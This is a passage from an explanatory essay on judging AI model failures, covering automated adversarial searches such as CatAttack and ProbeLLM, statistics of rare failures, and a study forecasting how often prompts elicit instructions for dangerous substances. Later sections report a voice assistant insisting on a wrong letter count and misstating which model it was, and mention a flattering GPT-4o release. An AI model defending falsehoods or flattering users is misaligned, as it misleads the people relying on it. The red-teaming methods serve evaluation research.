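Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used such a loop, called CatAttack, to look for irrelevant text that makes models fail at mathematics. GPT-4o added a phrase to a problem, DeepSeek V3 solved it, and a third model compared the answer with the known solution. If the answer was still right, GPT-4o received V3's reply and tried another phrase, up to 20 times. They used V3 because the intended target, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, was too slow and expensive for so many attempts.

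| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Problems sampled | 2,000 |
| V3 was right without added text | 1,618 |
| V3 was wrong with added text | 574 |
| R1 was also wrong | about 114 |
| A human check confirmed R1's error | about 55 |

The last figure is an estimate based on the human check. Only 60% of the altered problems that R1 appeared to get wrong still had their original meaning, and in about 80% of those, R1's answer really was wrong. So about half of the apparent successes were false, even though GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the meaning and criticize its own changes.

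Rajeev and colleagues then chose three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", and a question asking whether the answer could be around 175. On 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three problems to ten, counting a problem as an error if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer.

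That threefold increase is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three sentences give the model three chances to make a mistake. If 1.5% is its error rate for a single attempt, and its errors are independent, then three attempts without any added text would produce at least one error in

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of problems. In practice, a model tends to repeat its errors on the same difficult problems, so the true figure is probably lower. The separate results are more informative. For R1, the savings advice raised the error rate 1.7 times and the question about 175 doubled it. The paper's abstract says that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of an error, but its results table appears to show no increase for R1.

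The most effective sentence suggests an answer, so it isn't really irrelevant. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found a length of 61. With the hint added, it ran into contradictions and settled on 175, explaining that the problem suggested this number. Other added text may waste time more than it causes errors. With one of the three sentences added, R1's replies were at least twice as long in 16.2% of cases.

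AutoBencher searches for questions on a given subject, such as history, that are important, difficult and novel. A set of questions counts as novel if it ranks models differently from existing tests. ChatGPT answered about 60% of AutoBencher's questions correctly, compared with more than 97% on an earlier model-written set. Difficulty was one of the goals of the search, so the lower score shows mainly that the search worked. Wu and colleagues' SaliTrap has the same limitation because it also uses adversarial selection.

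### Choosing where to look next

An automated search has to decide whether to keep exploring a question that has already led to errors or try a different subject. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, have a program choose between the two as it goes along. It gives each question a score based on the follow-up questions it has already tried:

$$\text{score} = \frac{E}{N} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

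Here $N$ is the number of follow-up questions tried so far and $E$ is the number that the model got wrong. $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the value of $N$ for the question one step earlier, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the program favours questions it has barely explored. The program continues from the question with the highest score.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is 20. A question with 6 errors in 10 follow-ups scores 1.15, while one with 1 error in 2 scores 1.72. The program picks the second question, despite its lower error rate, because two follow-ups are too few to estimate that rate well.

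In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote questions starting from examples in five existing benchmarks, used web search and Python to work out the answers, and judged the replies. Each of the 12 models tested was given 500 questions. A question cost less than 10 cents, so testing one model cost less than $50. Even fairly capable models had high error rates. DeepSeek V3.2's was between 36% and 46%, depending on the benchmark.

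These percentages depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 32% of the questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those from the older Llama 3.3. *ProbeLLM* takes the results as a sign that the method works with different question writers. But Llama may have written more faulty questions or answers, which would inflate GPT-5.2's error rate.

People who checked a sample of the questions judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with the judging model every time, but even a reliable judge will mark a correct reply wrong if the reference answer is wrong. In a separate comparison of model generations, GPT-5.2's error rate was 29%. If 6.4% of the reference answers there were also wrong, those answers could account for more than a fifth of its apparent errors.

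The search also tends to find different weaknesses from the ones people post online. As OpenAI's models improved, their remaining errors became concentrated in specialist subjects, including the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels. The search counts any question that a model fails as a success, however hard the question is for people. To find something like the car wash question, it would also need to select for questions that most people can answer.

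### Checking whether an error comes back

An automated search can also test its own explanation of a failure. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose an agent analyses some data but stops without saving the report. The program generates a possible explanation, that the agent tends to skip the last step, and creates "sibling" tasks to test it. These also require a saved file but use different data or a different format.

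If the error comes back in at least two-thirds of three or more sibling tasks, the program classifies it as a behaviour of the agent. If it never comes back, the program attributes it to the original task. This is the same reasoning as rewording a question by hand. The label doesn't mean that the agent usually makes the mistake, because one occurrence is enough for a task to count and the agent normally gets three attempts at each. With three sibling tasks, an error that occurs in 30% of attempts would therefore reach the two-thirds threshold about 73% of the time.

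A faulty task could make a good agent look bad, so the program checks each task before using it. It first confirms that a known solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate model then checks for missing requirements and shortcuts, and it caught some invalid tasks that had passed the first two checks.

The search covered 22 combinations of models and software and produced 1,244 explained failures, which the program grouped into 536 descriptions. In one group, the agent kept doing research until its time ran out and never created the required file. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions the program had assigned to failures. When shown similar descriptions that didn't apply, they rejected 83.3% and mistakenly accepted the rest.

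## What does one wrong answer prove, and how does it become a measurement?

*ProbeAgent* attributes an error to an agent only after the error has come back in similar tasks. Most screenshots of odd prompts come without any such check. People use them to support anything from "this can happen" to "this model can't reason", and those claims need very different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
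|---|---|
| The failure can happen | One genuine reply, with the model's name and settings |
| It happens often | Many runs of the same prompt, with every result reported |
| A whole class of questions fails | Many questions from a class the tester defined beforehand |
| The model lacks an ability | Failures that persist when the tester removes other obstacles |

A single wrong answer proves only that the failure can happen, which is sometimes enough. If a model should never give instructions for making a poison, one reply that gives them shows that its safeguards are imperfect.

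### How often does the prompt fail?

A screenshot doesn't show how many people tried the prompt and got a good answer. Suppose a prompt fails 1% of the time and 200 people try it. The chance that at least one of them sees a failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

The person who sees a model fail also has the most reason to post the failure. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* observes that people like to share good replies, but critics like to share bad ones even more. A prompt known for a famous failure could therefore fail 1% of the time or 100% of the time.

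Running the prompt repeatedly and reporting every result solves this problem, but a few runs leave a wide range of possible rates. If a model is right in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ runs, the Wilson interval gives a range for its true success rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten in Wunderlich's car wash test, which gives a range of about 40% to 89% for its true accuracy. It could therefore be wrong more than half the time or only about one time in nine. With 70 correct answers out of 100, the range would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

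Ten correct answers out of ten is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, by the usual 95% standard, because a model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting ten right in a row ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 correct answers in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. At temperature 0 they are nearly identical, so a hundred failures may be little more evidence than one. The same commenter points out that a prompt can fail every time at temperature 0 even if the model would almost always succeed when the software drew several replies and picked the best.

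### Failures too rare for a small test

Developers face the opposite problem. A test of a thousand prompts can miss a failure that will occur many times among millions of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before they happen. For each prompt they estimate its elicitation probability, $p_i$, which is the chance that one reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If users send $n$ prompts once each, the chance of at least one such reply is

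$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

With 200 prompts that each have a probability of 1%, this is the 87% from the earlier example.

A prompt that gets a harmless reply may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, so these probabilities contain information that a list of passes and failures lacks. The highest probabilities matter most, and they rise as the number of prompts grows because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective prompt.

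Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by roughly the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. They estimated this factor from the ten highest probabilities in a small test and used it to predict $Q(n)$ for a larger set of prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The values of $-\ln Q(n)$ are 6.91 and 4.61, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying this factor for each further tenfold increase in prompts predicts an elicitation probability of about 5% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who read only one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures.

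Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

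A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the highest ten.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling replies. In a smaller test with sampled replies, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

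The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. It can estimate how bad the answers to those kinds of prompts become at scale, but it can't predict failures on kinds the test left out.

### Does a whole class of questions fail?

A tester who writes 20 questions like the car wash one and runs each ten times has 200 replies, but these may give little more information than 20 replies would. If a model always passes half the questions in a class and always fails the other half, repeating a question adds nothing. The 95% margin of error on the estimated failure rate is then about 22 percentage points either way with the 20 repeated questions, compared with about 7 for 200 different questions. Once the tester has a rough failure rate for each question, adding questions usually helps more than adding runs.

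The tester also has to choose the questions without looking at how the model answers them. For a class such as "errands for which the customer must bring an object", the tester can do this by listing objects, shops and distances and combining them at random. "Questions that fooled GPT-5.4" is not a fair class, because the model's failures define it.

Such adversarial selection distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 200 questions that A missed, A scores 0% on them and B scores about 80%, although the two models are equally good. In practice the gap is smaller, because models share many of their errors.

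Some of A's errors may also have been bad luck in sampling. If they all were, A would get about 80% of the same 200 questions right on a second run. Testers who collect failures should therefore rerun each question before deciding it is hard for the model.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect with 18 language models and four benchmarks. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

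On one benchmark, MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the questions were filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. With scores so close together, a few questions could change the ranking considerably.

The ranking was also unfair to the model that did the filtering. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places on the set it had filtered, and none rose. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in benchmarks where people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large did clearly worse than guessing on two question sets written to fool it.

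Five people labelled each of the MNLI questions, and filtering with stronger models left more questions on which the labellers disagreed. Some of these questions may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Filtering with several models might make the ranking fairer, but it wouldn't remove this problem.

The models in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none was a modern chat assistant. The bias still follows from the selection itself, but a real difference in ability can outweigh it, as seems to have happened in SaliTrap.

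### Should a striking failure outweigh many successes?

Averages can mislead too, as shown by a dispute over theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. In early 2023, Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed standard tests of this ability about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* by making small changes to the stories in Kosinski's tests.

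In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% that the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" would continue with "chocolate", which is correct. It barely changed its answer when Ullman changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the label:

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
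|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she believes told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Some of the changes are more convincing tests than others. If Sam can't read and can't see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe it holds either snack, but the unfinished sentence prompts the model to name one. The transparent bag is a much better test, because Sam has a clear reason to believe it holds popcorn.

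GPT-3.5 made similar errors in a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When Ullman changed the story so that Mark also left and came back, and asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket a 99% probability.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 simple multiplication questions, such as 5 × 5, but completely fails at 213 × 261. Its score is over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorized those answers and never learned to multiply.

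The argument is sound when memorization would explain both the successes and the failure. But many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads because they lose track of intermediate results. A tester should let the machine write out the steps before concluding that it can't multiply.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) replied in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that the failures Ullman reported may have little to do with theory of mind. They changed the transparent container story in small steps to test different explanations. Their results suggest that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. Ullman had acknowledged a similar possibility for one of the cat stories, writing that the error might come from a poor grasp of the scene.

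According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study found that stating such implications outright corrected many of the errors on Ullman's stories. This supports the reply, but the added sentence could also help simply by mentioning the right answer again. A control story could mention the popcorn just as often while giving Sam no way to know about it. A model that tracks beliefs should then answer "chocolate" again.

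Results from newer models don't settle the dispute. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony. But GPT-4's training data probably included the published tests, and in other work, large models that passed one classic test didn't always pass reworded versions of it.

Ullman chose not to build a benchmark of altered stories, because developers could train models on them and the models could pass without having the ability the stories test. This is a reasonable concern, but his paper describes only some of the stories he tried, so it can't show how often such changes cause errors. A secret set of stories, drawn at random from a defined class, would deal with both problems.

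A result from one version of a story may depend on its spacing. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 also gave the wrong answer when asked what Sam, with the transparent bag, loves eating, but he later found that his prompt had accidentally contained a double space. With a single space, the model favoured the correct "popcorn", at 58%, but with two it favoured "chocolate", at 53%. The difference supports his view that irrelevant details easily threw the model off.

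### When does failure mean that the ability is missing?

Early users of GPT-3 often answered its critics by saying that a prompt can prove that a model has some knowledge, but not that the knowledge is missing. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, as GPT-3 did when the prompt included an instruction to reject nonsense. On this view, anyone who claims that a model can't do something has to show that no reasonable prompt works.

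Psychologists make a similar distinction between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with babies. They drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they look longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface. So they apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

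Firestone recommends giving machines the limitations of people, giving people the limitations of machines, or adapting the task to each. For example, image classifiers confidently label some meaningless patterns as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People see only a pattern. But they can describe it however they like, while the classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list. When Firestone and a colleague gave people such a list, the people chose the classifier's label more often than chance would predict.

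The distinction can also strengthen a claim of inability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but this could be because of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the shape of his throat can't be the whole explanation. Similarly, Firestone reports that nine image-recognition networks could learn to judge whether two shapes touched, but did little better than chance at judging whether the shapes were the same, even after training on that task.

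The format of the answer is an important obstacle for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may fail a false-belief test because it can't answer in the required form. The probabilities it gives to the possible answers may still show that it favours the right one.

The search for a prompt that works can go wrong as well. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and guesses the answers to five yes-or-no questions. It has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. If a tester tries 20 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt produces a perfect score is

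$$1 - \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^{20} \approx 0.47$$

A prompt can also give the answer away. The tester should therefore try the successful prompt on new questions, including some with the opposite answer. If the model answers those correctly too, that is good evidence that it has the ability, no matter how many other prompts failed.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers almost always apply the distinction in one direction. They readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability, but seldom consider that it can fail despite having it. Ullman defends starting from scepticism because people see minds everywhere, even in the wind. This tendency is a good reason to demand strong evidence before crediting a model with theory of mind, but it doesn't make a failed test better evidence that the ability is missing.

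Someone who gets bad advice about a car wash is no better off because another prompt would have produced good advice. The failure rate with ordinary prompts is therefore the right measure of a model's reliability, even if the model could do better with help.

### Claims that go too far the other way

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers also make models look less capable than they are. One cause is adversarial selection. As long as a model makes any mistakes, a tester can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. A tester could do the same to a careful person, who will sometimes disagree with the majority about the correct answer. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability.

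Another cause is citing old failures as if they applied to current models. Papers were still citing Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment with misleading sentences years later as evidence about "current" systems. On one of the experiment's two sets of altered passages, the best program Jia and Liang studied scored 39 out of 100, while a 2019 model scored 69. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained language models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019.

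He worries that exaggerating failures will damage researchers' credibility. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust critics who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their justified warnings about harm. He recommends that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

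Bowman doesn't ask for the same details when a model succeeds because, he argues, developers will try to preserve successes in the next model but not failures. This helps explain why reports of failures go out of date faster. But reports of successes need the same care, since a prompt picked because it worked is just as unrepresentative as one picked because it failed.

### From anecdote to measurement

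Each step from a screenshot to a measurement removes a different explanation for the wrong answer:

| Step | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt in new conversations | The reply was an unlucky draw |
| Reword the prompt | One phrase, token or space caused the error |
| Add the other half of a minimal pair | The model gives the same answer whatever the question |
| Sample a defined family of questions | The tester happened to find the one question that fails |
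| Give people the same questions | The question is unclear, or hard for everyone |
| Fix the analysis beforehand | The tester picked the most striking result afterwards |

Li and colleagues' study of the car wash question and its relatives covers most of these steps.

It is easy to compare models with people unfairly. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people in experiments often get instructions, practice questions and checks that they are paying attention, while the model gets only the question. A fair test would give the model the same instructions and examples, or give people none.

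The opposite mistake is to compare a model with an ideal person who never slips. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) proposes treating errors consistently, either by discounting some of the model's errors, as researchers do with people's, or by counting people's errors too, under matched conditions. Researchers should therefore compare a model's score on the car wash question with the 71.5% of people who chose "drive", not with a perfect score.

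Fixing the analysis beforehand matters because a tester makes many small choices. Someone who keeps rewording a question until the model fails will more likely than not get a failure within 14 attempts, even if the model fails only 5% of the time. Similarly, if a tester makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, there is about a 64% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

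Testers can still explore freely at first, since that is how most odd prompts are found. Once they have a guess about what goes wrong, they should write down the family of questions, the number of runs, the acceptable answers and the comparison they will make. They should then draw new questions and leave out the one that gave them the idea, because they already know the model got it wrong.

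## Do these failures disappear as models improve, and do they matter in use?

Marcus and Davis ran their 157 tests of GPT-3 for *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, and concluded that the model had a poor grasp of reality. Two years later, a newer version of GPT-3 answered several of their prompts sensibly. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet* (2022), expected such errors to keep disappearing as models grew larger. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that some of the examples had been fixed but the weakness behind them had not.

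### The exchange between Alexander and Marcus

Alexander describes a cycle in which a company releases a model, critics find trivial tasks it fails, and they argue that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does the tasks, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones.

Alexander tried two sets of prompts on the newer GPT-3. The first came from an essay that Marcus wrote in January 2020 about GPT-2, the previous model. GPT-2 had answered that two trophies plus one made five, and it had continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". The newer model got five of nine prompts from the essay right, or seven on a generous reading. The second set was six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in the 2020 article. Alexander gave the newer model 4.5 points out of six.

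Some of Alexander's marks are debatable. He counted the Hamburg prompt as correct, although the speaker now claimed fluent German while denying being a native speaker. In another prompt, the speaker leaves their keys in a bar and goes home, and the text continues "My keys are now". The newer model put them in the speaker's purse. Alexander thinks the word "now" suggests that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, the model correctly placed them in the bar.

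The bigger problem is that he retested only the prompts that the old model had failed. Davis pointed out that this method can't detect backsliding, where a newer model fails a prompt that the old one passed. When Davis reran the full set, he found a modest overall improvement, with fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some backsliding.

At least two of Alexander's four clear successes weren't new either. Marcus and Davis had run most prompts at two settings, and the original GPT-3 had passed the prompts about the dining table and about stirring lemonade with a cigarette at one setting and failed them at the other. The newer model's sensible answers to these two prompts could have been luck in sampling. The grape juice prompt is better evidence of progress, because the drinker died or was alarmed in all four of the original model's continuations but not in the newer model's.

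Marcus accepts that models have become more likely to answer any given example correctly. He argues that new failures of the same kind are still easy to find, and he thinks this suggests that the models still lack a working picture of the world. After people discovered that telling GPT-3 to think step by step improved its reasoning, Davis found such a failure on his first attempt. He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 wrote that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and so answered nine months.

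Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting full access to GPT-4. Winning that bet would have proved little without a count of the prompts they tried, since 200 prompts should produce about ten failures even in a model that is right 95% of the time.

Marcus suggested that it might take three paragraphs to make GPT-4 fail instead of one, but shorter prompts continued to work for a long time. In February 2026, most of the 53 models that Wunderlich tested gave wrong answers to a two-sentence prompt about a car wash. Five of them were right every time, however, and in CORE-100 some of the newest models missed no condition of that type while others still missed about half. New failures of the same kind kept appearing, as Marcus expected, but by 2026 a given failure no longer affected every leading model.

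### Three ways a prompt can stop working

A model may pass a prompt it used to fail because it has become better at that kind of task. It may also have seen the prompt and its answer in training, or the developer may have added an instruction that deals with it.

Developers have a reason to fix famous examples first. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, Willison (2024) says he has heard that they talk internally about "screenshot attacks", faults whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. The easiest fix would be to correct the model's answer to the one prompt shown.

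People suspected OpenAI of this early on. A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2022) describes asking GPT-3 to explain a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 used to invent a different story each time, including one about the prices of corn and krill, but later it always replied that there was no known reason for the correlation. A stored answer would produce this uniformity, but so would a retrained model at a low temperature. Alexander tested for stored answers by pairing each of Marcus's prompts with a similar one of his own, and found no sign of them. His test would detect single examples added by a developer, but not training on hundreds of similar questions.

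Instructions are easier to detect because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. Besides the advice to number letters before counting them, O'Reilly quotes a line that told Claude to repeat every condition in a user's message word for word when given a classic puzzle, to make sure it wasn't a new variant. Willison suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things a model did before its developer told it not to.

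Breunig (2025) compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that the newer one omits the advice on counting. He infers that Anthropic had trained the new model to count step by step, making the advice unnecessary. That is plausible, but a company might also drop an instruction because it did little good or made every request longer. Breunig also noticed a new instruction not to open a reply with flattery. It appeared about a month after OpenAI had trouble with a flattering version of GPT-4o, which he thinks was too late for Anthropic to retrain its model. An instruction can therefore be a quick fix until the next round of training.

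Unseen variants help distinguish between the three explanations. Suppose a model used to miscount letters in most words and now answers the strawberry question correctly. A tester can ask about another word, such as "refrigerator", which has four r's. The tester can then repeat both questions through the programming interface, without the system prompt. The table shows what to expect if only one of the explanations applies.

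| Test | The ability improved | The example entered training | The developer added an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strawberry" in the app | Right | Right | Right |
| "Refrigerator" in the app | Right | Often wrong | Right, if the instruction covers all words |
| "Strawberry" without the system prompt | Right | Right | Often wrong |
| "Refrigerator" without the system prompt | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |

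To check whether a famous failure still occurs, most people repeat the test in the first row, which can't distinguish between the explanations.

Training on many examples makes the first two columns harder to tell apart. When Conde and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on r's, it gained an ability that barely extended to a's. A tester therefore needs variants that are progressively less like the original: another word, another letter, and another task, such as finding a letter's position.

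The variants must also be about as hard as the original. Language Log's *AI counting again* reports that a version of Gemini 2.0 correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but miscounted the e's in the first sentence of the US Declaration of Independence. That sentence contains 50 e's, and a model that can reliably count three letters might still miscount 50, so the error doesn't show that the model had memorized the answer for "strawberry".

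### The blueberry question

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and promoted it as a PhD-level expert. That day Healy (2025) asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". The answer is two, but GPT-5 gave a different number and defended it through several rounds of objections. Meyer, in *The GPT-5 Launch Was Concerning*, asked the same question and also got a wrong answer that the model defended, though one of Healy's students got the right answer.

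The student may have gotten a better answer by chance, since sampling is random. The student may also have reached a different model, because ChatGPT sent some questions to a fast model and others to a reasoning model, both under the name GPT-5. Three reports are too few to show how often the error occurred.

"Blueberry" was a natural variant to try a year after "strawberry" became famous, and GPT-5's errors on it suggest that any fix for the older question didn't fully carry over. But someone would have to ask about both words many times under the same conditions to show that GPT-5 had only learned the answer for "strawberry".

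The blog minimaxir (2025) proposed asking a wide range of models the blueberry question to see how often each was right. If the tokenizer made counting letters impossible, every model should fail. Such a test also provides a baseline for later models, which recollections of past failures can't do. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, writes that most models from 2024 counted letters wrong about half the time. In Uzan and Pinter's tests, seven models got only 23% of letter counts wrong on average, so a claim that models have improved since 2024 depends heavily on which figure is the starting point.

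Readers suggested Healy could get the right answer by wording his prompt better. He replied that a company can't sell a model as an expert that people can consult in ordinary language, then blame the user when it fails an ordinary question. This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI promoted the model, because customers won't prepare special prompts, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 couldn't count letters. Meyer says it would be stupid to conclude from "blueberry" that human-level AI will never arrive, but admits that such errors raise doubts.

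### Which system gave the answer?

In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews miscounted letters as well as treating "disregard" as a command. According to PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*, TechCrunch noticed that a search for the number of p's in "Google" produced the answer two. PC Gamer's reporter got the same result. When he asked about r's in "enigmatic", the summary gave the answer as one, followed by the correct spelling, which has no r. Divya (2026) lists more examples from social media, including an f in "Google", an o in "Gmail" and a second m in "Gemini".

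The right answer to all of these questions is zero, except for the m's in "Gemini". Models seldom invented letters in Fu and colleagues' tests, so these errors may have a different cause from the strawberry miscount. Asking how many p's a word has implies that it has some, so the summaries may have been based on a false premise, as they were with invented sayings. If so, "Is there a p in Google?" should have caused fewer errors.

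Google told TechCrunch that counting within words was "a known challenge for LLMs" and that it was working on a fix. PC Gamer's reporter later stopped getting the wrong answer in Chrome but still got it in Firefox. He suspected that Google was switching off summaries for some searches while it looked for a solution, as it seems to have done for "disregard".

Spelling had been a problem for AI Overviews for over a year. In February 2025, Language Log's *AI Overview jokes* asked for chemical elements that end in "um" but not "ium". One summary named only aluminum, missing platinum and several others, and a later one apparently found none.

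The most misleading case was a video that a content creator called Husk posted on 13 September 2026, described in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026). Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen", and it said three. It continued to insist on three even after correctly spelling the word aloud, with all four e's. It had also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model.

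An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode actually used GPT-Live-1, an older model, and had not passed the question to a stronger one. A model's answer about its own identity is poor evidence of which model it is, because the answer may come from its instructions or be a guess.

GPT-Live-1 was also new, but OpenAI had built it for conversation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published three days before the video, describes a model that can listen and speak at the same time and delegate deeper reasoning to other models. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* explains that the voice model itself determines whether a question would benefit from such help. Free accounts get a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, by default.

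This arrangement works only if the voice model can identify the questions it can't handle. A question about one word sounds easy, so the model may not delegate it. Husk asked why the model hadn't delegated the question after the user repeatedly objected, and the employee called this a good point.

The video therefore provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-6 can count letters. It does show a fault in a product that people used, which a high benchmark score for GPT-6 would not have revealed. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI can't spell its own name* argues that errors in AI Overviews matter more because many users can no longer opt out. A screenshot is evidence about the whole system that produced the reply, including the model, its instructions, its tools and any rule for choosing between models. To test the best model, a tester has to select it by name and turn on its reasoning mode.

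### What people infer from an easy mistake

Miscounting the letters in "seventeen" does little harm in itself, but it could do more by changing what people trust the model with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing one of a model's answers changes what people expect of it on other questions. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers didn't name any models. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic.

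For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change it and trained a small language model called BERT to predict when this would happen. Across 10,000 new pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, people were unlikely to change their expectations about a hard chemistry question after seeing a model answer a basic question about colour correctly, but were more likely to change them after seeing it get the basic question wrong.

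These percentages are BERT's predictions, though Vafa and colleagues say the survey responses showed the same pattern. The percentages also measure how often people change their minds, not by how much. A viral screenshot may have a different effect from one answer in a survey, especially on people who have used the model for months.

People can also become too confident in a model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve the harder problems may trust it with all three subjects. If the user gives it 100 questions on each, it gets 200 of 300 right, or 67%. The first model, trusted only with arithmetic, gets all its questions right.

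To test this with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

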